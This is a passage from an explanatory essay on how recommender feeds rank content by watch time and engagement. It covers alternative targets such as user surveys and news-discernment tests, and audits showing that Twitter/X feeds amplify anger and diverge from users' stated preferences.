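# Making recommender systems reward accuracy and users' judgment instead of watch time

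## How feeds rank by watch time and why it pays

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a website or app sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems produce YouTube's home page, the list of suggestions beside a YouTube video, and the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X. These services have free basic versions and earn most of their revenue from advertising. Their operators have mostly built the software to predict engagement, which is recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time (the minutes people spend viewing). On a video platform, watch time is the form of engagement most closely tied to revenue.

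Critics of ranking by engagement usually complain that people click on and watch plenty of material they would not, on reflection, call worth their time, and that some of it is false. Changing this requires knowing how a feed orders items, how that order earns money, and what ranking by engagement gets right, which is more than its critics tend to acknowledge.

### From billions of videos to an ordered list

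*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academics and industry veterans, describes four stages in building a feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then gathers candidates from what remains, which can run to billions of items, so this step has to be quick and rough. X, for instance, draws roughly half its candidates from accounts the user follows and half from posts that people with similar interests engaged with. The software then ranks the candidates by scoring each one for this user at this moment and sorting by score. Finally, the platform rearranges the list for other purposes, typically to break up runs of similar items, since a monotonous feed may do well today but wear people out over months.

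Ranking is the stage that matters most here. For each candidate, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to click, like, comment or share, and how long the user will watch. Much of this is less exotic than it sounds. According to Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, the best predictors are often the user's own past rate of engagement with similar items and other people's rate of engagement with this one. The platform then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

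score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each p is a predicted response, either a probability (such as the chance of a like) or an expected quantity (such as minutes watched). Each w is the weight the platform gives that response. A weight can be negative if the platform would rather avoid the response, such as a tap on "not interested".

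A company builds its priorities into the feed through the weights it chooses. In 2023, Twitter, now X, became the first major social platform to publish its formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the formula was a weighted combination of predicted engagement. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, interpreted the weights as counting a like half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75 times as much as a retweet. Different weights would have produced a different feed from the same posts. X now makes the predictions with a much larger model, but according to its May 2026 description of the code, the last step is still to weight and combine them.

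Some systems replace the visible sum with a neural network. Staff assign a value to each kind of past behavior, and the network learns to predict the value of showing a given item to a given person. Staff still choose what counts, through the values they assign. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a September 2026 interview that YouTube's weighting differs between people and even for the same person at different times, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. Time spent may be more informative on a television, and a like or dislike more informative on a phone.

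In a 2016 paper that Cunningham quotes, YouTube engineers wrote that the final ranking objective was generally "a simple function of expected watch time per impression". An impression is one showing of one video to one user.

### Two videos

Suppose a platform has one slot to fill and two candidates, with invented numbers.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 6% |
| Minutes watched after a click | 8 | 10 |
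| Expected minutes per showing | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected ad revenue per showing | $0.0020 | $0.0015 |
| Viewers who would call it worth their time | 30% | 70% |

Expected minutes are the chance of a click times the minutes watched after a click. Suppose the platform shows one ad for every four minutes of viewing and earns one cent per ad. Each minute then earns a quarter of a cent, so showing A once earns 0.8 × $0.0025, or $0.002, and showing B once earns $0.0015. Over a million showings, A earns $2,000 and B earns $1,500. A ranks first on revenue as well as minutes because revenue in this setup is minutes multiplied by a constant.

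B does better in the last row. Out of a thousand showings, A draws 100 viewers, of whom 30 would say it was worth their time and 70 would not. B draws 60, of whom 42 would say it was worth it and 18 would not. So B leaves more people satisfied and about a quarter as many dissatisfied, but it still ranks second because the score has no term for what viewers think afterward. A platform that put B first would give up a quarter of the revenue from that slot.

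The platform might recover some of that revenue. Per thousand showings, B earns 50 cents less than A but satisfies 12 more viewers. If each extra satisfied viewer brings in a little over four cents of later business by returning more often, B makes up the difference, and a purely commercial platform should prefer it. The choice then depends on whether satisfied viewers do return more often, and on whether anyone at the company measures this.

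YouTube's own engineers have described much the same link between watch time and ad revenue, though real advertising is more complicated than one cent per four minutes. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, based on an interview with the engineering director Cristos Goodrow, explains that the longer someone watches a video, the more likely YouTube can place an ad in it, and the more time people spend on the site overall, the more ads they see. Moehring and colleagues add that heavier use also generates more data about users, which the platform uses to target ads better, giving it a stronger reason to seek heavier use. Inside the company, product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, so a designer whose change would take a year to show benefits has a harder time justifying it than one whose change raises watch time this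 month.

On an ad-funded site, more time spent watching ordinary videos means more money, but some videos earn less. Goodrow wrote on YouTube's blog in 2021 that many advertisers opt out of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules, so each viewing is a lost chance to sell an ad. Subscription revenue is also tied less closely to watch time, since the monthly fee is the same however long the subscriber watches.

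### YouTube's switch from views to minutes

YouTube began ranking by watch time to fix the problems with ranking by views. When Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, YouTube's team valued video views above everything else and was using machine learning to maximize clicks. View counts rose sharply. Then the engineers looked at what people were doing. Someone who searched for footage of a fight would click on a clip with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would back out and try the next clip, which was often more of the same. YouTube counted each of these failed attempts as a view, and therefore as a success.

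On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it suggested. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until he saw that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Some creators' views and income collapsed, including those of one who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. In October, YouTube extended the change to search and summarized the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

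YouTube told creators that year that it favored watch time because people who watch more are presumably happier with what they have found, and because longer viewing "opens up more opportunities to generate revenue for our partners". According to the post, the software favored videos that led to more viewing over the whole visit to the site, including whatever the person watched next, so creators could not rank higher simply by making videos shorter to raise the share that viewers finished.

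Clicks reflect what a thumbnail promises, so the reform fixed a real fault by switching to watch time, which depends at least partly on whether the video delivers. But viewers can keep watching without getting anything out of it, as YouTube's staff have since acknowledged. In a 2021 post, Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal" and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. By then, the company was also surveying viewers about what they had watched. In 2026, Beaupré gave the example of a viewer who stays for a payoff that never arrives.

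YouTube's help page now lists two goals for the system: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. Beaupré described the aim as long-term value, which YouTube gauges by whether people return and feel the platform gave them value. He gave no figures, and his interviewer was a YouTube employee, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight YouTube still gives watch time. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent.

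### The case for ranking by engagement

The best argument for engagement ranking rests on retention, which means whether users are still coming back weeks or months later. People who feel tricked or drained by a feed can leave, so if engagement ranking mostly worked against users, those with engagement-ranked feeds should leave faster than those without them.

Companies have compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, by randomly assigning users to each. Cunningham estimates that ranking increases daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99% in the long run. He says the true difference is larger, because one user's comments and likes make the service better for others, and an experiment on a fraction of users misses most of that effect. He also says that company leaders care about engagement mainly as a means to retention, and would give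 up a good deal of engagement for more retention.

The ranges are Cunningham's own summary, and the two Meta experiments he describes in detail support only the claim about time spent. In 2020, three months of chronological ranking cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and apparently still falling. Neither experiment reported the effect on daily users, so outsiders have to take the claim that people return less often to an unranked feed largely on trust. That claim is believable, because most listed platforms report active users to investors every quarter, and a company that was losing users because of its ranking would have a strong reason to stop ranking that way.

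A chronological feed is a weak baseline, however. It favors whoever posts most often, which is why Moehring and colleagues say it naturally rewards spam-like behavior. Beating it shows that ranking by engagement is better than hardly ranking at all, but some other ranking might be better still.

Cunningham's evidence suggests that showing people less of some high-engagement content can improve long-run retention. Facebook found that posts begging for likes, links to pages full of ads, copied material and headlines that withhold the point all drew high engagement. When it ranked them lower in the feed, long-run retention rose in most cases. Cunningham's explanation is that engagement measures immediate appeal. He compares this to shops selling apples only by how they look, which would leave people with beautiful apples that had little taste.

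So engagement goes with retention, quality goes with retention, and yet engagement and quality pull against each other. Cunningham's appendix shows how the three fit together. Let e be an item's predicted engagement, q its predicted quality and r its effect on retention, all measured on a standard scale. Write ρₑ for the correlation of engagement with retention, ρ_q for that of quality with retention, and γ for that of engagement with quality. If the three follow a joint normal distribution, the best estimate of r is

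E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) · e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) · q] / (1 − γ²)

With both ρ's positive and γ negative, both brackets are positive, so a platform that cared only about retention should still reward quality separately. For example, made-up values of 0.3 for ρₑ, 0.1 for ρ_q and −0.2 for γ give engagement a weight of about 0.33 and quality about 0.17. Quality gets half the weight of engagement, even though its link to retention is only a third as strong, because ranking on engagement alone selects against quality.

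This self-correction works only when content disappoints users. A bad headline does so within seconds, but a false claim about a vaccine may never disappoint viewers who don't find out it is false or whose politics it suits. Cunningham notes that misinformation often does suit users' politics. He also reports that demoting abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan material often reduces retention. A company that optimized perfectly for retention could remove the clickbait and still recommend falsehoods that its users enjoy.

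### Three things that "judgment" can mean

Proposals to make feeds serve people's judgment can have quite different aims, and the word hides this.

One aim is accurate content. A video is accurate if its claims fit the facts, regardless of who is watching or how much they like it. Checking this requires someone who knows the subject.

Another is to follow users' considered judgment, meaning what they say an item is worth when asked to reflect on it, rather than what they clicked or watched. The 30% and 70% in the example are figures of this kind. The "long-term user value" that Moehring and colleagues want platforms to pursue is broadly the same idea, since they define it by users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations".

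Judgment quality is how well a user's beliefs and decisions match the facts after using the platform. It is a property of the user, and no single video determines it. A feed could show someone accurate reports of every plane crash of the past decade and still leave them badly wrong about the danger of flying.

Platforms have found that users' considered judgment can favor inaccurate content. Goodrow wrote that a viewer may report being very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but that YouTube does not want to recommend them. Cunningham says that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time" when platforms ask. Video B could get its 70% whether it was a careful documentary or a well-made film about the flat Earth, and a platform that moved it to the top of the feed because of that score would be following its users' considered judgment either way. The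 platform would need someone to check the claims to learn which kind of film it was promoting. It would also have to test viewers afterward and compare them with similar people who never saw the film to learn how it affected their beliefs.

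## Deciding what to reward instead of watch time

A platform can use a target in its ranking formula, which needs a number for every item it might show to every user. It can also use a target in the experiments that decide whether to keep a new formula, which need only an average for each group of users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) treat these as different kinds of objective in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some of the candidates below can be measured with a five-second answer, while others require a 45-minute test. A measure that takes far too long to collect for ranking may still be practical for an experiment.

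### Asking people what they thought

An item-level survey is a question about one post or video, such as whether it was worth the user's time. It is the most direct measure of considered judgment, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The platform chooses respondents at random, so the answers are less skewed than likes and comments, which often come mostly from a small share of users. Surveys also detect dislike that engagement doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

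Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and workshop participants said it was hard to get any rating but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. That is why one YouTube survey had a single negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got quite different answers to the questions of whether a post made the user angry and whether it would make people angry.

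Answers are also scarce, because each question interrupts someone. Platforms therefore ask about a tiny fraction of items and train a model to guess the other answers. One platform reported that its guesses typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If the relationship is linear, a video that the model places two standard deviations above average will, on average, get real answers only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Some of that shortfall is noise in the answers, since the same person might answer differently tomorrow, but a ranking based on the guesses still reflects users' judgment only weakly.

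Asking users later might get a more considered answer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from the observation that many users seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. A platform could ask users the next day whether they would spend the evening the same way again. Some platforms already do something similar by asking users at the start of a visit about their previous one. Such a question can reveal that a user regrets spending three hours watching videos, even if each video seemed fine at the time.

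A platform that asks users about a whole visit can't tell which of forty videos made the visit a bad one. It also never hears from the people who regretted the visit so much that they didn't come back. And general satisfaction barely changes when a platform changes its ranking. An internal Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues cite described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

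### Testing what people believe

Neither kind of survey measures whether viewers became better informed. Finding that out requires testing what they believe. Researchers usually show people a mix of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers have found false, and ask which they believe. This measures discernment, which is the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe.

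Suppose a user starts out believing 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and then changes in one of two ways.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment | Skepticism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| After learning to tell them apart better | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| After becoming more suspicious of everything | 60% | 20% | 0.4 | +0.2 |

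Both changes halve the user's belief in false headlines, so a platform that measured only that would count them as equal successes. Their discernment scores differ, because in the last row belief in true and false headlines falls by 20 points each, which leaves the score at 0.4. For this reason, *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends judging such efforts by how well people tell true from false.

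The last column shows the error rate on true headlines minus the error rate on false ones, a measure from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025). A positive number means the user leans toward doubt, and a negative number means they lean toward gullibility. At the start, the user wrongly rejects 20% of true headlines and wrongly accepts 40% of false ones, which gives −0.2.

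The last row describes a real danger. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, almost all of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. The Hong Kong results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. When the researchers retested the American participants a week later, all the effects had gone. A platform that tests people straight after they use the feed could therefore be measuring an effect that won't last.

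Most people seem to have more to gain from believing true news than from doubting false news. Pfänder and Altay pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations.

Discernment is flawed too, because it gives true and false claims equal weight however common each is. Suppose a feed has 95 true headlines and 5 false ones. At the start, the user judges 79 of the 100 correctly (76 true and 3 false). After the improvement to 0.5, the user gets only 70.5 right on average, and after the slide into suspicion, 61. So discernment can go up while the user makes more mistakes. This may be a good trade if the false claims are about vaccines and the true ones are about football, but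 a platform can't tell it is making that trade unless it reports the two rates separately. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* does roughly this, giving scores for spotting real news, spotting fake news, distrust and naivety alongside the overall score.

Researchers also differ over how to calculate the score. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* uses d′, which converts each share to a position on the normal curve before subtracting. The first and last rows of the table have the same d′, about 1.10. A user who believes 95% of true headlines and 55% of false ones scores 0.4 by simple subtraction, the same as the user at the start, but about 1.52 by d′. A platform should choose its formula before it sees the results.

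### Confidence and knowledge

A discernment score counts a hunch the same as a certainty, though people act on them differently. Calibration is how well people's stated confidence matches their accuracy. If a well-calibrated person is 70% sure of each of a hundred claims, about 70 of them turn out to be right.

In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024) asked 258 people recruited from French business and engineering schools to read 48 short news items and give the chance out of 100 that each was true or false. To reward honest answers, the computer then drew a random number from 1 to 100. If the participant's confidence was at least that high, they won about a dollar for a correct judgment. If it was lower, they got a lottery ticket whose percent chance of winning was the number drawn. Participants who overstated their confidence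 would therefore miss lotteries with better odds, while those who understated it would accept lotteries with worse ones.

Participants were right 51.6% of the time, which is about chance, and their confidence explained 0.12% of the variation in whether they were right. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*. In two samples of about 500 people each, participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they were more confident in the particular judgment.

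The choice of headlines probably explains most of the conflict. Guigon and colleagues deliberately picked ambiguous headlines that people would judge no better than chance, so confidence had little accuracy to track. Banerjee and colleagues also recorded confidence on a seven-point scale, which can show whether people are right more often when they are surer, but not whether they are right 70% of the time when they are 70% sure. In both studies, the confidence score and discernment depend on the set of headlines as much as on the person. Asking people how good they think they are in general would be simpler, but it would not be an adequate substitute. General self-confidence went with worse discernment in the first of the two samples and had no clear relationship with it in the other.

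Calibration doesn't measure how much a person knows. Someone who answers 50% to every item and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but shows no ability to tell true items from false ones.

A test of news knowledge would fill some of that gap because its questions would cover facts rather than headlines, such as what a new law does or how often planes crash. It could identify the user from the earlier example who overestimates the danger of flying. But someone has to decide which facts a well-informed person should know and write new questions as the news changes. The test also needs a comparison group, since people learn from friends and television as well as from the feed.

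### What happens when a measure is rewarded

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded for raising it. When YouTube rewarded views, for example, misleading thumbnails multiplied because they attracted clicks. With each alternative to watch time, there is also an easy way to raise the number without improving anything.

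| Target | A cheap way to raise it | What would give this away |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level survey | Creators beg viewers for good ratings | Ratings rise but viewers return no more often |
| Later regret | The platform drives off the unhappiest users, who then aren't asked | Regret falls while more people quit |
| Discernment | The platform labels the well-known falsehoods that tests tend to use | Scores rise on old headlines but not on new ones |
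| Calibration | Users learn to answer "50%" | Calibration improves while discernment falls |
| News knowledge | The feed repeats the tested facts | Scores rise only on the tested topics |

Users already game the signals they control. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to help their own accounts or causes, and they say some platforms now limit how much such signals count. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that people may misstate their preferences to get better recommendations. Random surveys are harder to game than buttons because creators can ask for good ratings but can't choose who is surveyed. The tests of belief are probably the hardest for creators to game, since no single video changes the results much, but the easiest for the company itself, which could choose the headlines.

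### Who gets to decide

Some people object to replacing watch time with any of these because they think what people choose to watch is the best evidence of what they value. Choosing means giving something up, they argue, whereas people can say in a survey that they like documentaries without watching any. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 young adults built a feed for an invented person instead of themselves, partly so that they would feel less pressure to give respectable answers. People can also be poor at describing what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews with users and found that strong preferences against the resulting feeds became more common, as did strong preferences for them. The objection to rewarding accuracy is that a company with a billion users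 shouldn't decide what is true, because it will sometimes be wrong and will always have its own interests.

Choices made on impulse are poor evidence of what users want. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people who watch a video to the end may be enjoying it, frightened by it or trying to check its claims, and that watch time alone can't reliably tell these apart. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. Some changes to the content that raise engagement in the model also make users happier, but others make them less happy. Engagement can climb steadily under these harmful changes until users abruptly quit, so a platform that relies on retention may notice the problem very late.

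Defenders of choice could answer that anyone who dislikes a feed can stop clicking on it. A model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows what this would take. Suppose the user decides deliberately whether to start something but stops on impulse, and the software favors whatever brings the most expected minutes. Let L be how long the user stays with the tempting material once started, and M how long with the material the user actually wants. If the user always accepts the wanted material, the software will favor it only when

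(chance of accepting the tempting material) × L < M

If the tempting material holds the user for 20 minutes and the wanted material for 10, the user has to refuse the tempting material more than half the time for the wanted material to average more watch time. The software would treat someone who gives in 60% of the time as if they preferred the tempting material.

This is a good argument against letting watch time settle what users want, but it doesn't show that survey answers are correct. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, so satisfying preferences can't yet justify the systems. Companies have to settle the matter in practice anyway. Trattner notes that Facebook began accepting instructions in users' own words in October 2026, and that Meta combines them with its existing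 signals. When a user asks for less of a subject and then lingers on it, Meta's weights determine whether the request or the lingering counts for more.

Whether a claim is true is a separate question, and viewers' choices don't help answer it, since wanting to watch a claim is not evidence for it. A platform can't avoid the question by ranking on watch time, because that also determines which claims spread. It can avoid being the sole judge of accuracy, for example by relying on crowd ratings.

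In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) assess whose interests a ranking serves by comparing it with independent advice, which is roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. They list fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to depart from such advice. Some bring in money or data now, such as sponsored recommendations and creating more space for ads. Others, such as engagement and retention, bring benefits later. The rest concern influence, welfare and integrity, and include the public interest and the platform's safety. Watch time on an ad-funded site serves two of the commercial objectives, by creating ad space now and helping to retain users later. But a platform that promotes accurate news to viewers who would rather not see it also departs from independent advice. It may have good reasons, but it should defend them as public-interest reasons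 and not as service to the viewer.

Their October companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), rejects an unfiltered list as the benchmark, because selecting and ordering are part of the service. It gives a simple scoring rule for a shop:

score = v − α · p

Here v is the platform's estimate of what an offer is worth to the user, p is the price and α is the weight given to the price. With α at 1, the rule ranks offers by what the user gains after paying. On a free video site, p is mostly the viewer's time, so this rule would subtract the minutes that ranking by watch time adds. Those minutes are also partly evidence of v, because people stay longer with things they like, but a watch-time score doesn't separate v from p.

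### What a usable target needs

A target has to be valid, meaning it tracks what the platform says it wants. Item-level surveys are reasonably valid for users' considered judgment but poor for accuracy, and discernment is the reverse. A platform that wants to reward both accuracy and considered judgment therefore needs at least two measures.

The reward has to be hard to game, and the easiest protection is to keep one good measure out of the ranking formula. If a platform ranks by survey answers and separately tests how well a random sample of users can tell true claims from false ones, creators who learn to get better survey answers won't automatically raise the test scores.

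The measure has to be cheap enough for its use. Guigon and colleagues paid participants an average of $15.92 for 46 minutes, so testing people on every video would be too expensive, but an experiment could be affordable. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 6,300 people in each of two groups, which would cost roughly $200,000 at $15.92 per person. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people. These are small sums for a company with a billion users, but not for a university department.

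Finally, a target has to be legitimate, meaning that the people it affects could accept it if they knew how it worked. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. The resulting demotions may well be good, but users who thought they were giving an opinion were helping the company justify a decision it had already made. A platform that wants to demote falsehoods would do better to say so and to publish how it decides what is false.

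## Measuring how far a feed departs from users' judgment

A platform can compare its records of what people watched with its own surveys, but it rarely publishes either, so outsiders have to collect the evidence themselves. They need to know what the feed showed a group of users, what those users would have seen under a different ranking, and what the users think of the difference. Two teams have done this for Twitter, now X, without the company's help.

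### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's feed. The researchers recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a site where people do online tasks for pay. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen, while covering the screen so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. This chronological list reflects the participant's choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the lists comes from something other than that choice.

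Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. The question closest to considered judgment was whether they want to be shown tweets like that one when they use Twitter, which they could answer with yes, indifferent or no.

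The survey took about half an hour and paid $10, and people could take part up to four times. After dropping those who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,730 responses. They had wanted 2,000 but ran out of money. At $10 each, the 2,026 completed surveys would have cost about $20,000, so a university team can afford an audit like this.

| | Chronological list | Algorithm's list |
|---|---|---|
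| All tweets: author seems angry | 18% | 26% |
| Political tweets: author seems angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets: hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| All tweets: user does not want them | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: user does not want them | 16% | 22% |

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other side, by 0.24. The standard deviation here is the spread between participants in the chronological list. The average anger rating rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most tweets in both lists were calm, but the algorithm picked noticeably more of the angry ones. Its choices also left people feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, rate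 the tweets and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on participants misreading the tone.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Together, these results show a gap between engagement and considered judgment on people's own feeds, but it is easy to exaggerate. Participants still said they wanted 56% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 60% of those in the chronological list.

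Hostility may not be the only reason for the lower ratings. Some participants may have rejected tweets because they came from the other political side. About 77% of the participants leaned left, and figures in Milli and colleagues' supplement show that the algorithm roughly doubled the right-leaning share of the political tweets in these users' feeds, from 8% to 16%.

The chronological list isn't neutral either, since it favors accounts that post often. Tweets from the Reuters news agency appeared 532 times in the chronological lists and 14 times in the algorithm's, while Elon Musk's rose from 151 to 1,387. The audit therefore compared the algorithm with a feed full of news organizations, and it didn't measure whether the tweets were true.

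### Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted

For a third ranking, the researchers took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed had 0.11 standard deviations more anger and 0.05 more hostility than the chronological list. Twitter's algorithm had 0.47 more anger and 0.24 more hostility than the same list. Ranking by stated preference therefore removed about three-quarters of the anger that the algorithm had added and four-fifths of the hostility.

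But nearly all the hostility removed in the stated-preference feed was aimed at the user's own side. Tweets hostile to the user's opponents made up 34% of political tweets in the algorithm's feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. The stated-preference feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Giving users what they ask for may make their feeds more pleasant while leaving about as much hostility toward people they disagree with.

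Milli and colleagues dealt with much of this by taking half a point off any tweet hostile to the user's political opponents. Because the original scores were whole numbers, a hostile tweet the user wanted (now 0.5) still ranked above a non-hostile one the user was indifferent to (0), so the penalty changed the order only among tweets the user had rated equally. The share of political tweets that were hostile to the user's opponents fell to 17%, and users got as much of what they had asked for as before. Apparently they didn't much want the hostility itself, since they liked enough other tweets equally well.

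The exercise favors stated preferences in one way, because it ranks tweets by the user's actual answers. A platform would have to rely on predicted answers, which match the real ones only weakly. The exercise may also put stated preferences at a disadvantage, because an engagement algorithm picked half of the twenty tweets. A platform choosing from millions might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

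It is also unclear how general the tilt toward one's own side is. The researchers cite a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference made the feed favor users' own racial and religious groups less. They suggest that people may favor their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse.

### Comparing X's feed with users' values

In a newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of about individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, matching the sample to national figures for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their "For You" feed,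 which X's algorithm selects. A language model trained on human ratings then labeled the values each post expressed.

Not every post from a followed account reaches the "For You" feed, so the researchers could estimate which values made a post more likely to appear there. They then used a rank correlation to compare the resulting order of values with each person's own ranking of the 19 values. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

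People had chosen to follow accounts that suited them fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302 between their values and those in the accounts' posts. The algorithm's selection from those posts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A second round of the study found −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, which again showed a party difference but did not support the claim that X works against Republicans' values. X tended to promote posts expressing security, tradition and conformity to rules, and to hold back those about caring and concern for others.

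These correlations are weak, and they measure what users want to see less directly than Milli and colleagues' question did, because a person who values caring above tradition may still want to read a post about tradition. Participants also overestimated how well the feed matched their values. The values they believed X was promoting correlated positively with their own, at 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans. Asking users whether a feed reflects their values would therefore have missed the problem.

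The researchers looked for the cause in what people did during the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted content that fitted their values. Replies did not follow this pattern, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, and the algorithm treats each reply as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts.

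This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The data on personal engagement cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The researchers measured whether replies went to posts that clashed with people's values, not whether the replies were angry, and they say that testing the mechanism will take a larger causal study. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper and states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table suggest the opposite.

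Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the role of angry replies. He responded to the study by saying that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that attract attention by making people angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts the month before, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. If the change worked as he described, the 2024 correlations no longer describe the current feed, but checking this would require repeating the study.

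### Two models of why the gap arises

The audits show that a gap exists, but a platform trying to close it needs to know where it comes from. One possibility is the conflict between impulse and considered preference that Kleinberg and colleagues model. Their user watches one item after another, and four quantities describe the visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the user, on reflection, while the user still has a reason to be there.
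- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still has a reason to continue.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the user straight into the next one, whether or not there is a reason to continue. The paper calls this "moreishness".

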